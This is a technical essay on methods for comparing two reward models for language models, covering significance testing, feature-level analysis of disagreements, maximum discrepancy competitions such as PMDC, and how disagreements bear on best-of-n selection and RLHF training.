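A developer with seven reward models can compare 21 pairs. If all seven are equally good, about one of the 21 differences will still be significant at the 5% level on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this correction to compare seven ensembles of reward functions. Its threshold is .05/21, or .0024, so a difference with p = .04 no longer counts as significant. The five largest ensembles were statistically indistinguishable.

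Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and rejects at least as many hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with .05/21, the next with .05/20, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Either correction increases the amount of data needed. For Kotawala's 40 pairs, Bonferroni roughly doubled the number of questions required. A team that cares about only one comparison can avoid the correction by naming that comparison in advance.

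Picking out a model's best category raises the same problem. Kübler and colleagues describe a test for this. It finds the category with the most extreme split for its size, then simulates fair coin tosses in every category many times to see how often chance produces a split as extreme in any category. With ten categories of 40 disagreements each, A would need 29 wins in its best category for a significant result in a one-sided test, compared with 26 in a category chosen beforehand. *Qistas* more cautiously reports intervals but no tests for individual subject areas, and it marks any group of fewer than 25 pairs as too small.

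### Stopping when the result looks good

Labelling costs money, so a team may check the count after every batch and stop once p falls below .05. Each check is another chance for a false positive, and with enough checks a false positive becomes very likely. Fixing the number of labels in advance avoids this.

Kotawala describes an alternative that allows a check after every label. For each possible win share θ from 0.01 to 0.99, leaving out 0.50, calculate how much more probable the observed sequence of wins is under θ than under a fair coin:

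2^(b + c) × θ^b × (1 − θ)^c.

The team then averages over all values of θ. If the models are equally good, this average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the team checks it. A split of 30 to 10 gives about 32, which is enough to stop, while 210 to 190 gives about 0.1. In Kotawala's simulations, reaching the threshold took about twice as many contexts as a fixed-size test would have needed. This test is still worth using if A's lead might be much larger than the team planned for, since the labelling could then end early.

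## Finding out what the disagreements are about

Suppose reward models A and B disagree on 500 of 2,000 contexts, and each is right on 250 of them. McNemar's test gives p = 1. The 90% confidence interval for the accuracy gap runs from −1.8 to 1.8 percentage points, so a team with a two-point margin would declare the models equivalent. But the results are very different when the same contexts are divided by type of prompt.

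| Prompts | Contexts | Only A right | Only B right | d | w | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,000 | 150 | 50 | 20% | 75% | +10 points |
| Safety | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 30% | 33% | −10 points |
| All | 2,000 | 250 | 250 | 25% | 50% | 0 |

Two equally accurate models would produce a split as uneven as either of these less than once in ten million tries. The leads cancel only because the test set has as many coding prompts as safety prompts. If a share s of the prompts in use are about coding and the rest are about safety, A's expected lead is 20s − 10 points. A is eight points better for a programming assistant with 90% coding prompts, and B is six points better for a chatbot with 20%. A system that could recognise the type of prompt could send each one to the stronger model and, on an even mix, beat either model alone by five points. Accuracy also counts all mistakes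 equally, while a team may care much more about a bad choice on a safety prompt than on a coding prompt.

### Starting with categories

An analysis of this kind can go as follows.

1. Choose the categories before opening the labels, and assign contexts to them from the prompts alone.
2. Report the number of contexts, d and w for each category, with intervals.
3. Compare the discordant contexts with the concordant ones to see how they differ.
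4. On the discordant contexts, model which reward model wins from features of the two responses, such as length, formatting, refusal and correctness.

To judge whether two categories differ at step 2, the team should compare A's shares of the wins directly. A's shares for coding and safety are 42 points apart, with a standard error of about 4. A common mistake is to conclude that two categories differ because only one has a p-value below .05. If A wins 120 of 200 medical disagreements and 30 of 50 legal ones, the p-values are .005 and .16, but A's share is 60% in both.

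### Near-equal averages in RMGAP

For *RMGAP*, the benchmark of varied preferences, language models wrote four responses in deliberately different styles to each of 1,097 tasks, then wrote prompts that made each response the best fit. For example, someone drafting legal documents needs a short, formal definition of armed robbery, while someone running a workshop for teenagers needs a chatty one. Among the 24 reward models tested, several pairs have almost the same average accuracy but different strengths. The last four columns of the table below show the first model's lead over the second in percentage points.

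| Models | Average accuracy | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 8B) and Qwen3 235B | 69.97% / 69.77% | +0.9 | +2.1 | −4.8 | +2.6 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.99% / 67.83% | +1.5 | +0.8 | −3.3 | +1.7 |
| URM (Llama 3.1 8B) and Qwen3 8B | 67.33% / 67.13% | −1.6 | +3.2 | +1.2 | −2.0 |

The first model in each row is an ordinary reward model. In the top two rows, the second is a general language model that ranks all four responses together, and it scores higher than the reward model on reasoning but lower in every other category. In the bottom row, the second model judges one response at a time, and the pattern is different. This suggests that the higher reasoning scores come from ranking the responses together, or from using much larger models to do it.

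The label "reasoning" is slightly misleading here, because the benchmark was built from correct solutions that differ only in style. A model that leads in this domain is better at matching a solution's style to the request, not at spotting errors. The benchmark reports each model's accuracy but not which examples it got right, so d and w are unknown. Its 225 reasoning tasks yield 8,100 pairs, but these are far from independent.

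The two models in the top pair also differ in consistency. Each request comes in three wordings, and for 58% of requests the Skywork model ranked the four responses the same way under all three, compared with 16% for Qwen3 235B. (Qwen3 also saw the responses in random order, which may explain some of its changes.) Rephrasing the prompt might therefore remove many of the disagreements between these two models, so it is worth checking that both repeat their choices before trying to explain a disagreement.

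### From categories to features

Models with similar results in every category can still differ in which responses they favour. Known biases are a good source of features to examine. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and new ones involving answer order and the styles of particular language models. If A and B have different base models, the words of agency and communion that Christian and colleagues studied are also worth examining.

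The examples where the models agree provide a baseline. If one response is a refusal in 40% of disagreements and also in 40% of agreements, refusals don't appear to be what divides the models.

To see which features go with winning, a team can fit a logistic regression to the discordant contexts:

log-odds that A is right = α + Σ β_k × [f_k(A's choice) − f_k(B's choice)].

Here f_k is the value of feature k, such as the length of a response or whether it contains a list. A negative β for length means that A tends to lose when it picks the longer response. The constant α describes A's chances of winning when the two choices have the same features. Correctness is useful as a feature only if the reference judgment is something else, such as human preference. If the reference judgment is correctness itself, the feature predicts the winner perfectly without explaining why it won.

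A feature can be correlated with losing without causing it. Suppose A picked the longer response in 390 of the 500 disagreements in the coding and safety example.

| | A chose the longer response | A chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | A wins 90 of 120 (75%) | A wins 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Safety | A wins 90 of 270 (33%) | A wins 10 of 30 (33%) |
| All | A wins 180 of 390 (46%) | A wins 70 of 110 (64%) |

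Within each category, length makes no difference. The bottom row suggests that A loses because it overrates length, and the difference there is too large to be due to chance, but it arises because A chooses longer responses more often on safety prompts, where it is weaker. Including the category in the regression would correct for this.

The effect of a feature can also depend on the category of prompt. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model had no general preference for lists across 512 varied prompts, but had a strong one on 64 requests for how-to guides. A regression that gives lists a single coefficient would average these two effects.

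### SEAL: regressing rewards on features

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used regression to explain the reward itself rather than which response wins. They studied two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier model was trained on three datasets covering tasks such as summarising. The later one was also trained on Anthropic's 160,800 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text in those pairs for 19 features. The training was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included eloquence, positive sentiment and refusal.

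For each model, the team regressed the reward on the features, with a separate constant for each prompt. Each coefficient estimates how much more reward a text receives for having a feature, with the other features held fixed. The harmlessness coefficient rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while the eloquence coefficient fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

The team also counted how often each model agreed with the human label, and how often GPT-4 Turbo did.

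| | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 48% | 86% |
| Only the later model right | 26% | 74% |
| Only the earlier model right | 8% | 47% |
| Both models wrong | 18% | 34% |

The models disagreed on 34% of pairs, and the later one matched the label on about 76% of those. That doesn't show that it would choose better on new prompts, because it had trained on these pairs. The last column leaves out the 73% of pairs where GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference between the texts. Among the remaining pairs where only the earlier model matched the label, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label less than half the time, so some of those labels may be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo and the later model may also share a bias.

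SEAL's regression extends easily to comparing any two reward models. After dividing each model's scores by their typical spread within a prompt, we can fit the regression to both models on the same untouched pairs and subtract one set of coefficients from the other. A large difference between a feature's two coefficients means that the models reward that feature differently.

Revel and colleagues compared their two models with a different, less suitable method. They treated each model's rewards for the two texts as a point on a plane, measured the angle at the origin between the two models' points, and regressed that angle on the features. The angle depends on the arbitrary constant in each model's rewards, which has no effect on the model's choices.

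### Editing one feature at a time

Regression can adjust only for features that someone has measured. A more direct test is to edit a response so that only one feature changes, then score it again. But an edit can change other features too, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE*. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and scored them with a reward model called FsfairX. Average scores made it look as though opening vowels lowered a review's score. When they had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant, the false effect remained because GPT-4o also corrected the typos.

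RATE uses GPT-4o to rewrite each review twice, first to change the feature being tested and then to change it back. The first rewrite of one review changed it so that it no longer began with a vowel, but also fixed its typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The reward stayed at −5.6 when the second rewrite restored the opening vowel, so the increase came from fixing the typos. RATE therefore compares the two rewrites with each other, since both have been through GPT-4o. This works if GPT-4o's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the feature, and if they affect the reward independently of that feature.

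The correction matters when comparing real models. NCSOFT, a Korean games company, built a reward model to reduce several of FsfairX's suspected biases, including its preference for longer responses. RATE found that the new model reduced the length bias less than a simple comparison suggested, and that it might also have started to penalise complexity.

Instructions to the rewriter can help keep other features fixed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a language model make a vague answer more precise by going deeper into one point while keeping the answer about the same length. Without the length instruction, the test would mix the effects of vagueness and length.

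To test whether a feature causes two reward models to disagree, a team can remove it and see whether the disagreement goes away. Suppose A chose a bulleted answer and B chose plain prose in 200 contexts. After someone rewrites the bulleted answers as prose, the models agree on 90 of them. Many disagreements are close calls that almost any rewrite could end, so the team also turns the rewritten answers back into bullets and finds that the models still agree on 50. Only the difference, 40 of the 200, is evidence about bullets. This shows why the models chose differently but not which was right, since the original reference judgments may not apply to edited responses.

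### RewardExplainer: explanations tested by edits

For all these tests, someone has to think of the feature first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest features. Given a prompt and two responses that a reward model has scored, the language model writes short descriptions of what the reward model may be rewarding, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

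The explainer first learns from examples written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several explanations for each pair of responses. Another language model tests each explanation by adding the described behaviour to the lower-scored response and removing it from the higher-scored one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. He and colleagues then train the explainer to prefer passing explanations to failing ones.

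The tests covered three reward models, with 300 new pairs for each and three explanations per pair. The table shows how many explanations passed in both directions when the explainer was a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Reward model | Attributes from a fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer before edit feedback | Explainer after edit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 32% | 48% |
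| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 1.7B) | 23% | 35% | 27% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 38% | 43% |

Feedback from the edits clearly helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed. If edits moved the reward up or down at random, as many as a quarter of explanations could pass in both directions by chance. The trained explanations were much better at predicting which response the reward model had preferred, with 86% to 92% accuracy, but as with the typos and vowels, a feature can predict a preference without causing it.

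Some of the published edits also change more than they should. For a prompt about why cattle can fly, adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer raised its reward from 0.3 to 3.0. This edit gave the answer a direct opening, but it also added a clear, correct statement. Moving the direct statement to the end of a better answer, which left its content much the same, lowered the reward by only 1.3 points. Two language-model judges gave the edits average scores above 9 out of 10, but one of the judges was the model that made the edits.

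Explaining a reward also doesn't show whether the response deserved it. In another example, RM-Mistral preferred a step-by-step solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 that got v = 24 over a bare answer of v = 4. The edits confirmed that the model was rewarding the steps, but both answers are wrong (v is −1).

He et al. explained each reward model separately. To explain why models A and B disagree, a team could give the explainer each model's choice, then score every edited response with both models. If adding steps to a response raises both rewards by the same amount, relative to each model's usual spread, steps can't explain the disagreement. An explanation should pass only if the edit shifts A's preference more than B's. Nobody appears to have trained an explainer this way yet.

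### Does enough slicing always find something?

Testing twenty features in each of five categories makes 100 slices of the data, enough for several to look significant by chance. A correction for multiple comparisons can account for a list of slices written in advance, but not for a search in which someone reads disagreements until a pattern appears. Reading them is still worthwhile because it can reveal features nobody would have thought to list.

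Before anyone reads the 500 disagreements, the team splits them in half by prompt, with one half for exploring and the other for confirming. It can examine the first half however it likes, but has to write down two or three specific predictions before opening the second. The win share it reports should come from the second half.

Splitting the disagreements in half leaves less data for each test. Confirming A's advantage in a slice where it wins 65% of the time takes about 87 disagreements in the second half, and more if the team tests several predictions. The coding result would pass easily, since it has about 100 disagreements and needs only 31. A pattern that covers only 30 disagreements and isn't nearly as one-sided will need new data.

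Wang and colleagues used a similar procedure to search for biases in the Skywork model. A language model proposed features on training prompts and refined the promising ones over several rounds. The team then filtered the candidates on separate validation prompts, using edits from three language models and a Bonferroni correction. This left 17 candidates, including a preference for triple spaces between words. Only 10 of the 17 passed a stricter threshold on a third set of prompts.

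## Searching unlabelled data for the strongest disagreements

A test set of 2,000 labelled contexts can easily miss a rare fault. If a reward model badly overrates a kind of response that turns up in one context out of 5,000, the test set has a two-in-three chance of containing no example of it. But scoring takes much less work than labelling, so a team can run both models over a far larger unlabelled pool and label only the contexts where they disagree most strongly. Maximum discrepancy competitions, which began in vision science, are based on this idea.

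### From synthetic images to large pools

*Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) compares models that predict what people see, such as the contrast between a bright square and its background. The difference model defines contrast as the square's brightness minus the background's, and the ratio model divides that difference by the background's brightness. Suppose one image has a square of brightness 20 on a background of 10, and another has a square of 110 on a background of 100. The difference model gives both images the same contrast, but the ratio model gives the first ten times as much as the second. If people see a clear difference in contrast between them, the difference model is wrong.

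For photographs, a computer has to construct such pairs. It starts with a distorted photograph and adjusts the pixels to make one model's quality score as high or as low as possible while keeping the other's fixed. Wang and Simoncelli used 200 pairs made this way to compare mean squared error, the average squared difference between pixel values, with SSIM, an index of structural similarity. Five people, one of them an author, chose the better image in each pair. At medium and high distortion, these viewers found it much easier to tell apart images with equal mean squared error than images with equal SSIM, which counts in favour of SSIM. Wang and Simoncelli say that such a test can refute a model but not prove one correct, and they recommend using it alongside ordinary testing.

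Constructing images on which two models disagree requires the gradients of both, and the images can look highly unnatural. *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition* (Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, 2020) instead searched a large fixed pool of images to compare 16 image-quality models. The number of human judgments depends only on the number of models, so a larger pool requires no extra labelling.

*I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to eleven image classifiers and 168,000 unlabelled photographs from Flickr. For each pair of classifiers, people checked the 30 photographs where the two predictions were furthest apart in meaning. Exactly one classifier was right in 53.5% of cases. Both were right in 32.9%, since a photograph can show several things, and neither was right in 13.6%. Two classifiers with ImageNet accuracies of 73.36% and 73.31% finished two places apart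 in the competition.

### The reward-model competition step by step

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* first applied the method to reward models in January 2026. It calls its version PMDC and uses it to rank ten public reward models.

1. Collect prompts from six benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding, instructions, truthfulness and everyday reasoning. Rewrite them automatically into more varied and complex versions, in case the reward models have trained on the originals, and draw 1,000.
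2. For each prompt, pick five language models at random from a set of 20 and get one response from each. This gives 5,000 responses, or 10,000 pairs.
3. Score every response with all ten reward models.
4. Rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, using s′ = (s − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest scores that the model gives to any response in the pool.
5. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, find the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancy D, defined below.
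6. Ask Claude Sonnet 4 to choose the better response in each of these 450 cases. It can't call a tie.
7. Give a reward model a win when it agrees with Claude and its opponent doesn't. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to the wins, with reward models in place of responses, to get a ranking.

The rewriting may not have changed every prompt much. One published example, about calming an aggressive cat, is still formatted like a HellaSwag question, with a how-to heading and four possible endings.

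For reward models A and B and responses 1 and 2, the discrepancy is

D = |[s′_A(1) − s′_A(2)] − [s′_B(1) − s′_B(2)]|.

Suppose A's scores run from −20 to 30, and it gives response 1 a score of 15 and response 2 a score of −5. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, these become 0.70 and 0.30, so A scores response 1 higher by 0.40. B's scores run from −4 to 6, and it gives the same responses 0 and 3. These become 0.40 and 0.70, so B scores response 2 higher by 0.30. Then D = |0.40 − (−0.30)| = 0.70. D is the sum of the two margins when the models score different responses higher, and the difference between the margins when they score the same response higher.

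### Which models won

The agreement rate in the table is the share of a model's selected cases in which it preferred the same response as Claude.

| Rank | Reward model | Agreement with Claude | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% | 2.49 |
| 2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 1.27 |
| 3 | Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 65.3% | 0.75 |
| 4 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 0.07 |
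| 5 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 48.3% | 0.00 |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% | −0.19 |
| 7 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | −0.46 |
| 8 | Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | 36.7% | −0.51 |
| 9 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% | −1.01 |
| 10 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | −1.06 |

(With ten cases against each of nine opponents, a model has 90 cases, and no share of 90 rounds to 91.6%. The table must rest on some other count.)

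Judging by the gap in their scores, the top-ranked model would win about 97% of decisive cases against the bottom-ranked one. The two 27-billion-parameter models came first and second, which the team takes as a sign that size and architecture matter.

The competition's ranking differs substantially from the one on RewardBench 2. The most striking change is that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which did much better on RewardBench 2, came last in the competition, four places below the older Skywork model with the same base. The team concludes that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how robust it is, and sees the reordering as support for PMDC. But we would also expect a different order if the competition measured something other than average accuracy, or measured it badly. Choosing between these explanations would require a third standard, such as how well a policy does after training on each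 model, which the competition doesn't include.

### What the published cases look like

The paper prints five of the selected cases, and a Skywork-V2 model lost all five. The team finds three kinds of failure in them: preferring short answers, missing fine differences in quality, and applying the same standard to every task.

Some cases are less clear. In one, both responses to a question about a lemming jumping off a cliff explain that mass suicide is a myth and trace it to a 1958 Disney film. Claude preferred the fuller account. In another, the prompt asks for a funny and inspiring poem for Women's Day. Claude chose a bold free-verse poem over a charming rhymed one, but a reader could reasonably choose the other. In the cat question, both responses pick the same ending and differ mostly in how clearly they explain their reasons.

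The commentary on the cat question also contradicts the scores. It describes both reward models as favouring the first response, but QRM-Gemma gave that response 0.817 and the second 0.883. A few selected examples can suggest that the Skywork-V2 models undervalue detail, but establishing this would take a test on many pairs, such as adding detail to responses and rescoring them.

### A large discrepancy without a disagreement

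A disagreement always counts against at least one of the models, which is why *Controversial stimuli* (2019) synthesises images that vision models classify differently. But a large D doesn't always mean that two reward models disagree. Suppose A prefers response 1 by 0.90 and B prefers it by 0.05. Both choose the same response, yet D is 0.85, so PMDC would select this pair ahead of the earlier one, where D was 0.70 and the models chose differently. Only a D above 1 guarantees opposite choices. In the five published cases, D is between 0.60 and 0.83, though the scores show that the models did choose differently in all five.

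Same-choice cases were probably rare across the competition, because the average rate of agreement with Claude in the table is 49.9%. If two models always choose differently, exactly one of them agrees with Claude each time, so the average must be 50%. Many same-choice cases would probably have pushed it higher, because two reward models that agree are usually right. Such cases waste labels, but they don't affect the ranking because neither model gets a win.

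A team can easily avoid this waste by discarding same-choice pairs before ranking the rest. It may also want each model to score its choice well above the alternative. In the cat question, QRM-Gemma's margin was under 0.07, so its win there is weak evidence about its judgment. Wang and colleagues dealt with this in the image competition by keeping only photographs where both classifiers were at least 80% confident. For reward models, ranking the disagreements by the smaller of the two margins would have a similar effect.

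### The scale depends on a few extreme scores

Min-max scaling sets each model's scale by two responses, its highest-scoring and its lowest-scoring. Suppose the pool in the worked example also contains a garbled response that B scores at −54. B's range grows from 10 points to 60, so its margin on the original pair shrinks from 0.30 to 0.05 and D falls from 0.70 to 0.45, even though B's preferences between the original responses haven't changed.

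The arbitrary constants in Bradley–Terry scores cause a related problem. They cancel in the margin between two responses to the same prompt, but not in the range, which is computed over all prompts. A model whose constants vary a lot from prompt to prompt will therefore have a wide range and small rescaled margins.

How the margins are rescaled affects which of a model's mistakes the search can find. If A's rescaled margins are usually much larger than B's, the largest discrepancies will mostly come from examples where A's margin is large, and the examples with B's largest margins may never reach the top ten. In four of the five published cases, the model that lost had the larger margin. Five hand-picked cases can't establish a pattern, but they make it worth repeating the ranking with another scale, such as each model's typical spread within a prompt. The paper doesn't report such a test.

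### The robustness checks

The team did test the choice of judge, the number of cases and the random sampling.

To check its reliance on a single judge, Claude, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus and a panel of three language-processing researchers judge 200 of the selected pairs. Claude agreed with the panel's majority on 94.5% of them, with Gemini on 95.0% and with GLM on 96.0%. These rates are much higher than people usually reach on preference data, so the strongest disagreements seem to be easier to judge than ordinary ones. The agreement also makes it unlikely that quirks particular to Claude produced the spread from 92% to 25%. However, three researchers in one field are a narrow panel, and the check would not reveal preferences they share with the language models.

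Rankings based on the top five cases for each pair of reward models closely matched those based on the top 100. But even the top 100 are only the most extreme 1% of the 10,000 response pairs, so this shows only that the ranking is stable among extreme disagreements. It may not hold for ordinary ones.

The ranking also stayed much the same over five runs with freshly sampled prompts and language models. Rankings varied far more when the team picked ten response pairs at random for each pair of reward models. This comparison is unfair to random sampling because the random pairs came from the whole pool, including pairs on which the models agreed. If two reward models disagree on 20% of pairs, only about two of the ten will separate them. Ten randomly drawn disagreements would have been a better baseline. A stable ranking can also be wrong, since a fault that turns up in every sample will lower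 a model's rank every time.

PMDC's claimed 95.5% saving in labels comes from comparing its 450 judgments with the 10,000 needed to label every pair. A random sample limited to 450 judgments would give the same saving.

### Training on the selected pairs

The team also tried using the strongest disagreements as training data. They fine-tuned an ArmoRM-based reward model on 4,500 pairs that PMDC had selected and Claude had judged, then tested it on RewardBench 2.

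| Domain | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 53.4% | 54.5% | +1.1 |
| Focus | 64.2% | 58.8% | −5.4 |
| Mathematics | 51.6% | 56.1% | +4.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 36.6% | 38.1% | +1.5 |
| Safety | 78.0% | 76.4% | −1.6 |
| Ties | 57.0% | 64.1% | +7.1 |
| Overall, as published | 56.8% | 59.9% | +3.1 |

The published overall gain doesn't match the domain scores in the rows above it. The overall score before fine-tuning is the simple average of the six domains, but that average after fine-tuning is 58.0%, a gain of only 1.2 points. If we weight the domains by their number of prompts, the score falls slightly, because Focus has almost five times as many prompts as Ties. The team attributes the losses in Focus and Safety to the small size and limited coverage of the training set.

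The experiment also has no control group. Another 4,500 pairs, drawn at random and judged by Claude, might have helped as much or more. Without that comparison, the results can't show that strong disagreements make better training data than randomly drawn pairs.

### Strongest or randomly drawn disagreements?

Suppose A and B disagree on 2,000 of 10,000 pairs, and A is right on 1,100 of these, which makes it two percentage points more accurate than B overall. But A also gives enormous scores to responses in the wrong language. This happens in only ten pairs, which have the ten largest discrepancies in the pool. B would win a maximum discrepancy competition on those pairs 10 to 0.

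That result is useful because the team now knows about a fault it may want to fix before using A. A random sample of 200 disagreements would contain only one of the ten pairs on average, and would miss all of them about 35% of the time. But the sample would put A's win share near 55%, and with d = 20%, the team could calculate the accuracy gap and its standard error. The 10 to 0 score gives no estimate of either model's accuracy, or of how often the fault will matter. Ma and colleagues say that under their own method, a model that predicts well on most samples can still lose badly on a few corner cases.

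The agreement rates in the table need the same caution. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with Claude only 24.9% of the time, but its average accuracy on *RMGAP* was 68%, so it is not wrong about three-quarters of ordinary pairs. The rates also depend on the size of the pool. The top ten of ten million pairs would be more extreme than the top ten of 10,000, and a different model might win them. The win share among randomly drawn disagreements does not depend on pool size.

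Rankings from extreme cases sometimes match rankings by ordinary accuracy. In the image competition, the final ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking by ImageNet accuracy. In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) ranked seven language models on mathematics, using ten prompts for each pair of models. Prompts chosen for disagreement reproduced the order of the models' accuracy on GSM8K, except that the last two swapped places. Randomly chosen prompts put the second-best model fifth. This supports searching for disagreements when labels are very scarce, though it was a single comparison, and the models' accuracies ranged from 11% to 93%, whereas developers choosing between reward models usually face much smaller differences.

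Searching for disagreements can also reveal differences between models that other samples miss. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) tested how well six neural networks with the same architecture but different training predict people's judgments of how different two faces look. On faces chosen to make the networks disagree, one network matched people significantly better than the other five, which did not happen on random or systematically chosen faces. A team still needs an ordinary sample to measure how large a difference is in ordinary use.

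Searching for the strongest cases can also find the same failure repeatedly. When Feng and colleagues chose writing prompts by disagreement alone, four of the top ten were about poetry. They then added a penalty for prompts similar to those already chosen, and nearly every prompt involved a different task. The image competition allowed at most three photographs with the same predicted label. PMDC's formula has no such limit. With five responses per prompt, one overrated response can produce large discrepancies in all four of its pairs, so three prompts could fill the top ten. Taking at most one pair per prompt would prevent that.

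A team can use both kinds of sample if it records how it drew each one. Suppose it has 2,000 disagreements and labels the 100 strongest, plus 190 drawn at random from the other 1,900. A wins 20 of the 100 and 110 of the 190. Each context in the random sample stands for ten in the pool, so the estimated number of wins for A is 20 + 10 × 110 = 1,120, or 56% of all disagreements. Adding up the labels without weighting them would give A 130 wins out of 290, or 45%, and make B look better. The standard error of the 56% is about 3.2 percentage points as an estimate for this pool, compared with 2.7 for 290 labels drawn at random from all 2,000. The combined sample is slightly less precise, but it lets the team read all 100 of the strongest disagreements.

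## What the disagreements say about selection and training

A reward model that wins most of the disagreements makes better choices than the other on the test contexts. Whether people get better responses depends on how the team uses it. Best-of-n selection returns the response the reward model scores highest, so the result carries over almost directly. In training, the policy learns from the scores themselves, so two reward models that never disagree about which response is better can still produce quite different policies.

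### Best-of-n selection

A team that plans to sample 16 responses to every prompt and keep one can compare the reward models the same way. For each evaluation prompt, it samples 16 responses from the same policy, and people compare the two models' picks wherever they differ. The quality gap then estimates how much better the delivered responses would be with A than with B. The team doesn't need a theory of how accuracy relates to usefulness, as long as the prompts, the policy and n match the ones it will use in practice.

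Test sets made of pairs measure selection less directly. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, and 105 of those leave out the response that a given model ranks first. Two models can disagree about many of these pairs and still rank the same response first.

Choosing from many responses also gives a reward model more chances to pick one that it overrates. Suppose 2% of the policy's responses are fabrications. Model A ranks a fabrication above any ordinary response, and model B ranks it below. On pairs of ordinary responses, A is right 75% of the time and B 70%. On random pairs, A's accuracy is 72.0% and B's is 71.1%, so A is right on most of the pairs where they disagree. But A picks a fabrication for 28% of prompts when choosing from 16 responses and for 73% when choosing from 64, while B almost never picks one.

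Real reward models can get worse in this way. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* plots how often each model picks a correct response as the number of candidates rises from 1 to 32. On MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems, many of the models overoptimised, meaning that beyond some point they picked correct responses less often as the number of candidates grew.

A team that can check every response automatically doesn't need a new sample for each n. With N responses to a prompt, the one that a model ranks j-th is its top choice in a random subset of n with probability

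C(N − j, n − 1) / C(N, n).

Averaging the responses' quality with these weights gives the model's expected result for any n up to N. This is harder with human labels, because changing n can lead to picks that nobody has rated.

### The same ranking with different score gaps

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection. They prove that it is not always optimal for training, where the gaps between scores also matter.

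| Response | True quality | Probability at the start | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 49% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Excellent | 2 | 2% | 2 | 2 |

Both models rank the responses correctly, so d = 0. The average quality of the policy's responses starts at 0.53. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective with β = 1, training on A raises it to 0.91 and training on B raises it only to 0.71, because B barely distinguishes a poor response from a fair one. With β = 0.2, which penalizes drift from the starting policy less, training on A raises it only to 1.06 and training on B raises it to almost 2, because A barely distinguishes a fair response from an excellent one.

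Real training approaches this solution in small steps and often stops early, so speed matters too. Razin and colleagues relate speed to reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that the policy gives to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled responses. In the example it is 0.91 for A and 0.08 for B. (Multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variance by 100, so a fair comparison puts both models on a common scale first.)

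When the variance is low, the policy's likely responses all have similar scores, and each training step changes the policy very little. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles it. They also show, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets almost every pair wrong is fast because it gives one good response a far higher score than everything else.

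In their main experiment, they trained a policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, a public reward model, stood in for people's true preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs written by the policy and pairs from UltraFeedback, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

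| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, gaps shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

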